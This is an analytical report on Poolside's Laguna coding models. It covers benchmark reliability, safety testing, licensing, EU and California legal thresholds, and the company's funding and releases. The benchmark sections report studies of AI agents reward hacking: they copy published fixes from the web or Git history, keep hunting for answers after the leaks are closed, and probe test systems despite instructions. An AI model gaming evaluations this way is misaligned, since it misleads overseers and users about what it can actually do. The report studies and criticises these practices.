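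Small models have advanced too. Qwen reports 77.2% on Verified for Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model that outscores M.1 despite having fewer total parameters than XS.2. Its successor, Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in August, only one point behind the 1.7-trillion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Pro (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The index combines tests of coding, science and other knowledge work, so its scores can't be compared with the SWE scores. If Qwen 3.8 27B is dense like its predecessor, it generates tokens more slowly than XS.2 on the same machine.

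Google has added a 12B model to the Gemma 4 family. slb350, a hobbyist testing on a home computer, found in *Local LLM benchmarks on AMD Strix Halo* that it came close to the 31B version, which had the family's best combined score, 238 out of 285. Poolside has replaced XS.2 with XS 2.1, and reports in *Introducing Laguna XS 2.1* (2026) that the largest gain was on Multilingual, where the score rose 5.4 points to 63.1%. That is 4.1 points below the score Alibaba published for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April.

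## Can the benchmark scores be trusted?

The May scores allow a reasonable comparison of the two Laguna models, but they are a poor guide to small differences between these models and other companies' models. An agent can pass many of the tasks by finding the published answer, and a large share of the tasks have faulty tests or instructions.

### Finding the answer instead of solving the task

Poolside's May 2026 post *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. One of Poolside's models in training had reportedly gained about 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend because it was finding answers instead of solving the tasks. A jump that large in two days is suspicious, whether it means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the earlier score.

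The three SWE benchmarks are vulnerable because their tasks come from bugs whose fixes are already public. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says an agent can find a fix by searching the web or by looking in the project's Git history, the record of changes stored alongside the code. The copy of the project prepared for a test may still contain changes made after the bug report, including the fix. If the restaurant app were a benchmark task, an agent could copy the later change that gives the spare cent to the first diner and pass the hidden test. Poolside found that all four of its benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, were vulnerable to some degree.

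Cursor, the code editor company, measured how much such leaks can add to a score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain explains that the company had an AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 Max, without telling the auditor which had passed. Claude had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

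Cursor then removed the history, blocked network access except for software package downloads, and ran the test again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of its original successes, which made up about 55 of its 87 points. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks without the answer.

The effect varied widely between models. These are some of Cursor's results on SWE-bench Multilingual, as percentages of tasks solved:

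| Model | Normal test | Leaks closed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |

Closing the leaks shrinks Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0. Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, drops from level with GPT-5.4 to 3.6 points behind it. Leaks can therefore change a ranking even when every model takes the same test.

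Some of the lost points may not have come from hacking, because blocking the web also blocks documentation that a programmer would normally consult. The size of the effect also depends on the instructions, as Cursor saw more hacking when it told the model to keep working without stopping. Cursor promotes its own private benchmark, which gives it a reason to criticise public ones, but its own model had the largest drop in the study, from 74.7% to 54.0% on SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), by researchers at three Chinese institutions, reports a drop of similar size. GLM-5.2, one of the highest-ranked models, lost 21.5 points when the researchers closed four kinds of leak.

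### Poolside's safeguards and their limits

Before the May tests, Poolside removed the leaked history from the affected benchmarks and sent its fixes to the benchmarks' maintainers. It also built a language-model judge to look for these forms of cheating and ran it on every M.1 and XS.2 attempt behind the published scores. After that check and a manual review, Poolside "did not find significant reward hacking". It ran each benchmark four times and averaged the results.

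Web access is the weakest point, because Poolside lists web searches as one of the two ways to find the answer but doesn't describe blocking them. Some of its repairs involve tests that contact outside websites, so the test environments probably had at least some internet access during grading. In Cursor's audit, models got the answer from the web about six times as often as from the project's history. If the Laguna models could search the web while they worked, only the reviews afterwards could have kept copied answers from counting toward the final score.

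*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested several ways of detecting reward hacking on programming problems and found a language-model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases. Adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. But the agents in that study cheated by writing the expected outputs into the code or editing the test files, which leaves different traces from looking up a fix. An agent may also come across a fix while reading a project's website for legitimate reasons, which is a less clear case of hacking. Poolside has not published its judge's error rate, the number of attempts it flagged, or how much hacking would have counted as significant.

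Models still look for leaked answers after the leaks are closed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems, and some turned to more specialised methods when simple ones failed. Gui argues that models learn this habit in training environments that leak answers. The attempts alone can't prove this, but the explanation fits Poolside's weekend jump and Laguna S 2.1's searches for published solutions during training. NIST, the US standards agency, likewise warns that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking in training before they are evaluated.

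Telling a model not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't prevent it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the instructions. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in four cases the stricter instructions increased cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test system.

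Averaging four runs doesn't correct for cheating, because a model that finds the same published fix every time will score too high in all four. Poolside's accounts of the averaging also differ. Randery gives three to seven runs for the May scores, depending on the benchmark, while the technical report gives four for each. Randery's run counts are identical to those in the April announcement, so Poolside may have copied the old footnote.

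### Who repairs the tasks?

Poolside also repaired individual tasks, and most of the repairs in its list of changes look justified. One Terminal-Bench task allowed the agent to compile a program in the working folder, but its checker failed any solution that left the compiled file there. In a SWE-bench Verified task about the web framework Django, even the official fix could fail because of an unrelated database error. Poolside now ignores that error when it is the only failure.

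Even fair repairs to a benchmark can favour the company that makes them. Developers are most likely to notice a fault when it lowers their own model's score, and fixing such a fault can turn a failure into a pass but seldom the reverse. Rivals' published scores may come from tests with the same faults, or with different repairs.

Poolside lists repairs to 12 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Even if XS.2 had failed all 12 before the repairs and passed them all afterwards, its score would have risen by only 2.4 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where Poolside repaired four tasks, the limit is 1.3 points. Poolside's Terminal-Bench scores depend much more on the repairs, because it repaired 19 of the 89 tasks (21%), mostly by storing or updating outside software that the tasks need.

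### Why did the scores change between April and May?

Both models' scores rose on three benchmarks and fell on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table shows the changes in percentage points next to the fixes Poolside listed.

| Benchmark | M.1 | XS.2 | Leaked history removed | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +2.1 | +1.7 | not listed | 12 of 500 tasks |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −4.2 | −4.7 | all tasks | 4 of 300 tasks |
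| SWE-Bench Pro | +2.3 | +1.8 | all tasks | tasks from 3 projects |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +5.1 | +5.6 | not listed | 19 of 89 tasks |

Poolside also raised the context window to 256K tokens and the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 at the same time. It has not published tests of each change separately, so nobody outside the company can say exactly how much each contributed.

Removing the leaked answers is still the best explanation for the drop on Multilingual. The new context window and temperature applied to all four benchmarks, but scores on the other three rose. Repeated runs of XS.2's successor vary by about 1.4 points on Multilingual, so chance is unlikely to have lowered both models' scores by more than 4 points. If the new settings would otherwise have added about 2 points, as on Verified, the leak had raised each model's score by about 6 points. Composer 2.5 lost a similar 7.5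 points in Cursor's test, although Cursor also blocked the web.

This would mean that some of the April successes on Multilingual were copied answers. It doesn't explain why scores rose on SWE-Bench Pro, where Poolside lists the same kind of fix. Poolside may have closed that leak before April, since its model had exploited this benchmark during training, but the April announcement mentions only reliability repairs. Or the Laguna models may have used the leak on Pro so little that the gain from the new settings outweighed the loss from closing it.

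On Terminal-Bench, the rise of about 5 points equals about five tasks, and Poolside repaired 19 tasks. The repairs could explain the whole rise, unless Poolside had already made most of them before the April tests. Randery instead attributed M.1's new score to the longer context window. A longer window could plausibly help in long sessions, but not in attempts that never fill the old one.

Poolside later added a notice to its technical launch post that mentions "stronger scores" on the three benchmarks that rose but omits Multilingual. The technical report gives the lower Multilingual figures, but the launch post's table shows only the old, higher score.

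Poolside's release notes contain a third set of scores, most of them lower than both the April and the May figures. On Verified, M.1 scores 65.4% and XS.2 scores 64%. On Terminal-Bench, they score 32.7% and 29%. On Multilingual, XS.2 is ahead, with 60% to M.1's 57.4%. The notes don't name the harness or settings. They compare both models with the older Malibu 2.2, so the figures may come from an earlier test set-up or from unfinished versions of the models. Poolside's published scores for M.1 on Verified thus differ by more than 9 points, from 65.4% to 74.6%.

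### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

Sealing the test environment doesn't help if a task is faulty or the model already remembers the answer. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of both problems, as *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

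The company audited 138 of the 500 tasks, all of which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. The most common fault was a test that required a detail missing from the instructions. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.

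Those 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5 to 10%, and OpenAI did not audit the remaining 362. If the faulty tasks could not be passed honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The leading models have since scored above 95%. They may have guessed some of the missing details, but they probably also remembered some from training. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

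M.1's 74.6% and XS.2's 69.9% are below that ceiling, so they don't by themselves suggest memorisation. Memorisation can't be ruled out, though, because Poolside does not mention removing benchmark tasks from the training data or testing whether the models remember them. Outsiders could run such a test with the published weights.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its probe had found fewer and milder signs of memorised answers in that benchmark, but it later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 broken after a closer review, while a separate group of engineers counted 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

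Faults in Pro's tasks can lower or raise a model's score. One task's instructions show a single space at the start of a line, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly fails. Other tests check too little and let an incomplete solution pass. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the other review. XS.2's 46.3% on Pro could therefore understate or overstate its skill. If it had failed every broken task, it would have solved about two thirds of the sound ones, but that is an upper limit because it probably passed some broken tasks too.

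### What can a reader infer from a score or a gap?

The safest comparison is between M.1 and XS.2 in the May results, because Poolside tested them with the same harness, settings and repaired tasks. M.1 leads by 4.7 points on Verified, 5.4 on Multilingual, 2.9 on Pro and 10.1 on Terminal-Bench. Only the lead on Verified is larger than chance would normally produce, but M.1 is probably the better model because it leads on all four. The April scores aren't comparable with the May scores, because differences in testing alone can change a Multilingual score by 4 points.

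Comparisons with other companies' models are much weaker because the models were not all tested under the same conditions. Poolside took rivals' scores mainly from their developers' announcements, to avoid putting those models at a disadvantage in its own set-up. Each developer could therefore choose the conditions that suited its model.

*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), shows how much the harness can affect a score. GPT-5.4 Nano scored 52.1% in Codex, the coding agent from its developer, OpenAI, but 37.4% in Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line. CAIS had blocked the project history and the main GitHub addresses, so the harness is the most likely reason for the gap of nearly 15 points. Nano is 6 points ahead of XS.2 using OpenAI's published figure of 52.4%, but 9 points behind using the Terminus-2 figure. XS.2 might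 also score lower in Terminus-2, so neither gap settles which model is better.

A simple harness doesn't lower every score. In the same tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3 points higher in Terminus-2 than in Anthropic's published results, so no fixed correction works for all models.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is another example from Poolside's table. Haiku leads XS.2 by 3.4 points on SWE-Bench Verified, where Poolside uses Anthropic's published score. XS.2 leads by 6.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where Haiku's score comes from the benchmark's official leaderboard. The models may have different strengths, but on Pro Haiku also lacked the advantage of being tested by its own developer.

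Closing a leak for only one of two models also distorts the comparison between them. In April, M.1 was 0.1 points ahead of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Multilingual, and in May it was 4.1 points behind, although Qwen's score had not changed. If Alibaba tested its model with the leaked history still available, M.1 may be behind only because Poolside closed the leak in its own test. XS.2's lead over Gemma 4 31B on the same benchmark shrank from 10.7 points to 6.0 for the same reason.

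On SWE-Bench Pro, a gap of less than about 15 points between models from different developers is weak evidence that one is better, unless both were run on the same test. XS.2's 10.6-point lead over Gemma 4 31B on that benchmark is within this range.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Poolside provides some of this by listing its repairs and summarizing its search for cheating. It gives no second score, and its release notes link to the full records of the final tests only for the later Laguna S 2.1. Similar records for M.1 and XS.2 would let outsiders count how often the models looked up a fix.

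An organisation choosing a model can avoid much of the problem by testing the candidates on bugs it has already fixed in its own private code. Those fixes are not on the web, and the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The organisation still has to remove the later project history and run every model in the same harness. Using the same estimate of chance variation as for the public benchmarks, a test of 100 such bugs would reliably detect a difference of more than about 10 points.

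## What safety testing and legal duties come with the models?

Poolside's technical report and the models' download pages include no results on how much the Laguna models would help with cyberattacks or other misuse, or how often they refuse harmful requests. The main AI safety rules in the EU and California almost certainly did not require such tests, because Poolside used too little computing power to train the models. EU law does require a public summary of the training data, even for models with open weights.

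### What Poolside tested

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* covers two safety topics, cheating on benchmarks and whether the models follow rules in the system message. An agent that ignores a rule against using certain tools could delete files or publish private code. Poolside measured how often the models followed the rules but did not publish the rates. The report does not cover how the models respond to a user who asks for ransomware or to a web page with hidden instructions for agents.

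Poolside's published training recipe has no stage for teaching the models to refuse harmful requests. They may have learned to refuse some from the general chat examples, but reinforcement learning would have given an immediate refusal the same penalty as giving up at once. The tasks were ordinary programming, terminal and maths problems, so that penalty doesn't show that the finished models comply with harmful requests, but it would take testing to show that they refuse them.

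On the download pages for both models, Poolside advises against bypassing the models' "safety guardrails" without adding equivalent protections, but it doesn't describe the guardrails. Poolside's *Laguna S 2.1 base*, the page for a later model without post-training, has the same wording. Developers normally teach refusals in post-training, so the wording is probably standard text rather than a description of a particular safeguard.

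Poolside's *Acceptable Use Policy*, dated November 2024, refers readers to a Trust Center for the company's safety practices. The July 2026 launch post for Laguna S 2.1 has a section on limitations but none on safety or misuse. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for severe risks from advanced models. The list includes Magic, another start-up that builds coding models, but not Poolside. It appears to be older than the Laguna models, so Poolside may have adopted such a policy since.

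Users' own tests add little evidence about safety. When the forum member ran XS.2 on two DGX Sparks, hidden instructions leaked into its answer once, but one run isn't enough to tell how often this happens.

### What open weights change

A company that offers a model only through an API can suspend an abusive customer, add a filter or withdraw the model. These measures don't work on copies of the weights on other people's computers. Hugging Face has counted 88,602 downloads of XS.2 in one month, and 6,555 of M.1. If Poolside deleted both models from the site or released improved versions, existing copies would keep working unchanged, and their owners could pass them on.

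Users can also train a downloaded model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Suppose someone collects 5,000 examples of compliant answers, each 2,000 tokens long. One pass through these 10 million tokens would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations for XS.2, by the rule of thumb used earlier for pre-training. A single H200 chip running at 20% of its peak speed would finish in about 15 minutes, so collecting the examples would be more work than the training.

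Poolside can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it depends on others to report misuse. It has more control over its hosted service, but even there it disclaims responsibility for output. Poolside's *Terms of Use* (2026) states that the company does not "test, monitor, or verify output", but also that it may train on content flagged for safety review, which implies some screening.

The same openness lets outsiders run the tests that are missing from Poolside's documents. A researcher with a good personal computer can give XS.2 thousands of harmful requests and publish the refusal rate without permission. On the hosted version, some of that work could violate Poolside's policy against circumventing its safeguards. Researchers with the weights can also study the numbers inside the model, as Silva and colleagues did when they tried to predict whether XS.2's code was correct.

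Running the model locally avoids sending private code to Poolside. If people use the hosted products, Poolside may train on content that they submit as feedback or that it flags for safety review, even if they opt out of training. Running the model on an isolated network also prevents the agent from following hidden instructions to send code to an outsider.

The benefits of models at this level of capability probably outweigh the risks. XS.2 scored lower than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on all four coding benchmarks, and M.1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both rivals also have open weights, so someone looking for a free model to help with an attack gained little from Laguna. The best closed models are far ahead of both Laguna models.

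This argument has limits, because coding benchmarks don't measure hacking skill, and two models with similar scores may differ in how readily they help an attacker. Any developer slightly behind the best open model can make the same argument, so it doesn't show that open models as a group are safe. These limits are good reasons to run basic safety tests, but not to withhold models like Poolside's. The tests would require modest effort, since Poolside's coding benchmarks already took about 6,500 attempts per model, counting the four repeats.

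For most users, accidents are more likely than deliberate attacks. An agent with permission to run commands can damage a project by misunderstanding the task. Sandboxes and approval prompts reduce that risk with any model. NVIDIA also tells developers who build XS 2.1 into a product to test it further for their own use.

### What do the licences allow?

Poolside released M.1 and XS.2 under the Apache 2.0 software licence, which lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the models, including as part of a closed product. Anyone who passes on a copy must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark any files they changed. The licence also covers Poolside's patents, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses those patent rights. The copyright grant is perpetual and irrevocable, so Poolside can't withdraw it from people who follow the terms.

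XS 2.1 and S 2.1 are licensed under OpenMDW-1.1. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, created OpenMDW for AI models. Like Apache, it is permissive and allows commercial use. Its main advantage is that it was written to cover weights, code, documentation and data together, whereas lawyers have to apply Apache's software terms to model weights. The two licenses differ little in practice for someone who wants to run or retrain a Laguna model.

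For M.1, Poolside has published the base and post-trained versions and compressed copies. It has not released the training data for either model, the Titan training code or the judges it used to detect cheating and check rule-following. Neither licence requires it to release more. Apache 2.0 gives no warranty that the model is free of other people's copyright claims, and users bear that risk without being able to check what the model was trained on.

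Poolside writes on the M.1 page that people "should" use the model consistently with its use policy, which bans many things that Apache 2.0 allows, including surveillance software, warfare, and products that compete with Poolside's. But under the July 2026 terms, Poolside's models fall under their open-source licences and are not "Products". The policy therefore binds people who use the API or pool, but is probably only a request to those who run downloaded weights. Poolside can also agree different restrictions with government customers, which may explain how it can hold defence contracts while banning "battlefield management applications" for everyone else.

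### Which legal thresholds do the models cross?

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for all general-purpose AI models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced. The Act defines a general-purpose model by the wide range of tasks it can perform. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model that generates text normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act Any Clearer with Respect to GPAI Models?* (2025) points out that these guidelines are non-binding. Under Article 51 of the Act itself, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

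California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The table compares these thresholds with the pre-training estimates of 5.4 × 10²³ operations for XS.2 and 4.2 × 10²⁴ for M.1.

| Threshold | Operations | XS.2 | M.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 5.4 times the threshold | 42 times the threshold |
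| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 5% of the threshold | 42% of the threshold |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.5% of the threshold | 4% of the threshold |

Both models are very likely general-purpose models under EU law. Their focus on coding is unlikely to exempt them, because Poolside also trained them on general chat, science and reasoning.

M.1 is almost certainly below the Act's systemic-risk threshold, but it is close enough that computing beyond pre-training matters. The Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Mid-training and fine-tuning added at most 0.6% to M.1's total. Generating a pool of 4.4 trillion synthetic tokens would have brought M.1 to the threshold only if the generating model had hundreds of billions of active parameters, and Poolside could use fairly small models for most of this work. Reinforcement learning is the main unknown,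 but it would have needed more computing than pre-training to bring M.1 to the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it has little reason to do so given M.1's benchmark scores.

EU law requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. If training M.1 had taken two and a half times as much computing, it would have reached the threshold for this category, and the law would have required much of the testing that is missing from Poolside's documents. In California, developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. M.1 would have needed about 700 trillion training tokens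 to count as a frontier model in California.

### What the EU still requires of open models

The AI Act partly exempts open models below the systemic-risk level. To qualify, the developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it freely, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer then does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. XS.2 appears to have qualified from the start. M.1 could not qualify while Poolside offered it only through APIs and shared the weights on request. An enforceable use policy could endanger the exemption, because a licence that restricts use would no longer count as free.

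Poolside still has two duties: to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including website owners' requests not to use their content for training, and to publish a summary of the training data. WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) confirms that the summary requirement also covers open-source models. According to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), only models already on the EU market by 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Laguna models came out later, so they don't get the extra time.

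As Brandizzi notes, the duty applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Under the Commission's template, developers list the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. A completed summary would reveal more about Laguna's sources than the technical report, where Poolside names only Common Crawl.

It is unclear whether Poolside has published a summary of its training data. *GPAI Training Transparency*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, lists 80 such summaries and 46 models that appear to need one but don't have it. Poolside is in neither group, but neither is Alibaba's Qwen, so the lab may just not have assessed the company. Gemma 4 has a summary, which the lab graded C+ for transparency and C for usefulness. The EU began enforcing the requirement to publish these summaries on 2 August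 2026, and companies that don't comply risk fines.

People who retrain XS.2 usually don't take on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes its legal provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute. For XS.2, that would mean training it on about 10 trillion more tokens.

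## Why did Poolside publish its models, and what followed?

Poolside said it published the weights of XS.2 because it wanted feedback from outside users and wanted the West to have more open-weight models. In the launch post, Kant and Warner wrote that the quickest way to improve their work was to give it to people who would test its limits, and that the Western open-weight ecosystem was "still early in its development". Poolside now states the second reason more strongly on its website: "We believe the West needs strong open-weight models".

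Poolside's wish for feedback explains why it opened its models to the public, but not why it released the weights. API users can send feedback too, and the company also gets records of how they use the model. Poolside at first offered M.1 only through an API.

Poolside also had commercial reasons. The Next Web's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the open-weight coding model* describes the strategy as a bet that companies will pay to run a capable coding model on their own hardware. Open weights suit its government and defence customers, who can try a model on an isolated network before signing a contract. Poolside can still charge for the software and support that go with the model. In July 2026, Poolside released a bundle for installing its models in a customer's data centre or private cloud.

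Poolside presents Laguna as a way to avoid sending data to a foreign provider. This is an advantage over using a Chinese company's API, but not over running a downloaded Chinese model, which also needs no outside connection. Laguna's selling point over downloaded Chinese models is its Western origin.

### Lost chips and a failed funding round

Poolside raised $500 million in October 2024 at a valuation of $3 billion, with Nvidia and eBay among its backers. A year later CoreWeave (2025), which rents out AI chips, announced that it would supply Poolside with more than 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. CoreWeave also planned to provide cloud services for Project Horizon, Poolside's data-centre project in Texas.

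Poolside was trying to raise $2 billion at the time. According to Chang, in *Nvidia reportedly considers up to US$1 billion investment in AI startup Poolside*, Poolside had secured more than half, and Nvidia was considering investing up to $1 billion. Poolside planned to spend part of the new money on Nvidia's GB300 chips, so some of Nvidia's investment would have returned to it as sales.

The plan failed. Gear Live's *Nvidia Just Paid $6 Billion for a Startup It Didn’t Buy* (2026) cites a letter to shareholders in which Poolside said it had six weeks at the end of 2025 to raise $2 billion for a 40,000-chip cluster. It missed the deadline and lost the cluster. The Next Web says the funding round collapsed in April 2026, after CoreWeave had pulled out of the Texas project. Both accounts can be right if Poolside kept trying to raise money after losing the cluster.

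The lost cluster would have had more than six times as many chips as Poolside used for M.1. Without it, small models were the more realistic option, and free weights let investors and customers judge the work for themselves. Poolside has not linked the release to its finances, so this is an inference from the timing. XS.2 was already in training in March, so the April collapse can't have prompted it, but the loss of the cluster may have influenced the decision to build it.

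### The releases from May to July

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 28 April | XS.2 with open weights, M.1 through APIs |
| Late May | 256K context window for both models |
| Between late May and 22 June | Open weights for M.1 |
| 2 July | Laguna XS 2.1 |
| 21 July | Laguna S 2.1 |

Poolside has not said exactly when it released M.1's weights. In a post on the longer context window four weeks after the launch, Randery mentioned downloads only for XS.2. By 22 June, M.1 was also available on Poolside's Hugging Face page. Poolside gave up little of commercial value by releasing M.1, because the much smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was already free and did about as well on the coding benchmarks.

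Poolside's *Model release notes* date XS 2.1 to June, but the benchmark results in the announcement are from 2 July. Open Source For You's *Poolside AI Launches Open-Weight ‘Laguna’ Coding Models* (2026) also gives 2 July, though it wrongly calls XS 2.1 one of Poolside's first public models.

XS 2.1 has the same architecture as XS.2 but scored 5.4 points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual, at 63.1%, and 1.8 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 37.5%. The Terminal-Bench gain is well within the range of chance, and the Multilingual gain is close to the limit of that range. XS.2 had scored 62.4% on Multilingual in April, before Poolside removed leaked project history from the test. XS 2.1 therefore about matched that earlier score under stricter conditions, a real but modest improvement.

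Poolside announced that it would withdraw XS.2 from its own API a week after XS 2.1 came out. Developers could still rent XS.2 from the hosting company Baseten.

### Laguna S 2.1

Laguna S 2.1 was a much bigger step. It has 118 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active, which makes it about half the size of M.1 with a third as many parameters used per token. Poolside's Hugging Face page for the model, *Laguna S 2.1*, describes an enlarged version of the XS design with 48 layers, 12 of which use global attention, and 256 experts, 10 of which are used for each token. The context window holds about a million tokens.

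It scored 59.4% on SWE-Bench Pro and 78.5% on Multilingual, compared with M.1's 49.2% and 63.1%. On DeepSWE, the company Datacurve's test of longer tasks, it scored 40.4%, compared with 0.3% for XS 2.1.

Poolside used the same pre-training data as for XS 2.1 and attributes most of the improvement to post-training, which used 409,000 task environments and allowed longer attempts. It has not published an XS-sized model with the new post-training, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from the larger size.

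The model also scores much higher when it reasons before acting, but it writes considerably more tokens. The table shows scores in per cent and the average number of tokens the model wrote per attempt.

| Benchmark | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 71 | 79 | 23,000 | 101,000 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53 | 59 | 24,000 | 141,000 |
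| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 | 70 | 80,000 | 129,000 |
| DeepSWE | 17 | 40 | 99,000 | 249,000 |

With reasoning on, the model generated almost six times as many tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and scored 6 points higher. At 50 tokens per second, the average attempt would take 47 minutes to generate instead of 8. Reasoning was more worthwhile on DeepSWE, where it more than doubled the score while using two and a half times as many tokens. Users can only switch reasoning on or off, and Poolside acknowledges that the model sometimes reasons for longer than it should.

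### What the published trajectories add

Poolside published the trajectory of every attempt behind S 2.1's final scores, which it had not done for M.1 or XS.2. Anyone can now search these records for attempts that copied a published fix.

Such a check matters because Poolside runs its tests with internet access unless it states otherwise. Early in post-training, its language-model judge flagged fewer than 2% of attempts for possible reward hacking. Later it flagged more than half of attempts on the SWE benchmarks, because the model was looking up the original fix and applying it. Poolside then added a line to the task instructions telling the model not to use solutions from the internet, and the rate fell below 2% again. If the judge missed nothing, copied answers could have added at most about 2 points to a score.

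The extra instruction may disadvantage S 2.1 against rivals whose developers let them look things up. The earlier jump to more than half adds to doubts about the May scores of M.1 and XS.2, since those models probably had internet access too.

The DeepSWE result is the most convincing because Poolside turned off internet access for that test. However, S 2.1 ran in pool, while most of its rivals' scores come from mini-SWE-agent. Poolside argues that this gave S 2.1 no particular advantage, since many models reportedly do at least as well in mini-SWE-agent as in their own harnesses. That may not hold for S 2.1, which Poolside itself says is overfitted to pool.

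One of the published sessions contains a result that readers can check without trusting any benchmark. Poolside asked S 2.1 to solve a problem that Paul Erdős and three other mathematicians posed in 1975. It concerns the central binomial coefficients B(k), the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. The question is whether only finitely many products of these numbers are equal when all the values of k are different. After 68 minutes the model had found an infinite family of equal products:

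B(11+10n) × B(14+12n) × B(18+15n) × B(22+20n) = B(12+10n) × B(13+12n) × B(17+15n) × B(23+20n)

for every n from 0 upwards. To check it, note that B(k+1) is always 2(2k+1)/(k+1) times B(k). Each number on one side has a neighbour on the other, so the equation reduces to two ratios, and both come to 10(9+8n)/(6+5n). The answer to the question is therefore no.

GPT-5.2 Pro had already solved the problem in January 2026, with a different family. Poolside says S 2.1's knowledge cutoff is November 2025, so that proof is unlikely to have been in its training data. Still, the company chose this session as a showcase, and one success doesn't show how often the model fails at such problems.

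### Rivals in the West and in China

Poolside published Laguna S 2.1 as a Western alternative to models from the Chinese companies that lead in open weights. In a press release carried by AI Magazine's *Poolside releases Laguna S 2.1, the West’s most capable open-weight model*, Poolside argues that US companies offer their best systems only through closed APIs, which has left the West without a competitive open model. The table compares S 2.1 with other open-weight models, using scores Poolside collected in July.

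| Model | Developer | Total / active parameters (billions) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Laguna S 2.1** | Poolside, US | 118 / 8 | 70.2 | 59.4 | 40.4 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines, US | 975 / 41 | 63.8 | 54.3 | – |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia, US | 550 / 55 | 56.4 | – | – |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | 120 / 12 | 38.6 | – | – |
| Mistral Small 4 | Mistral, France | 119 / – | 21.4 | – | – |
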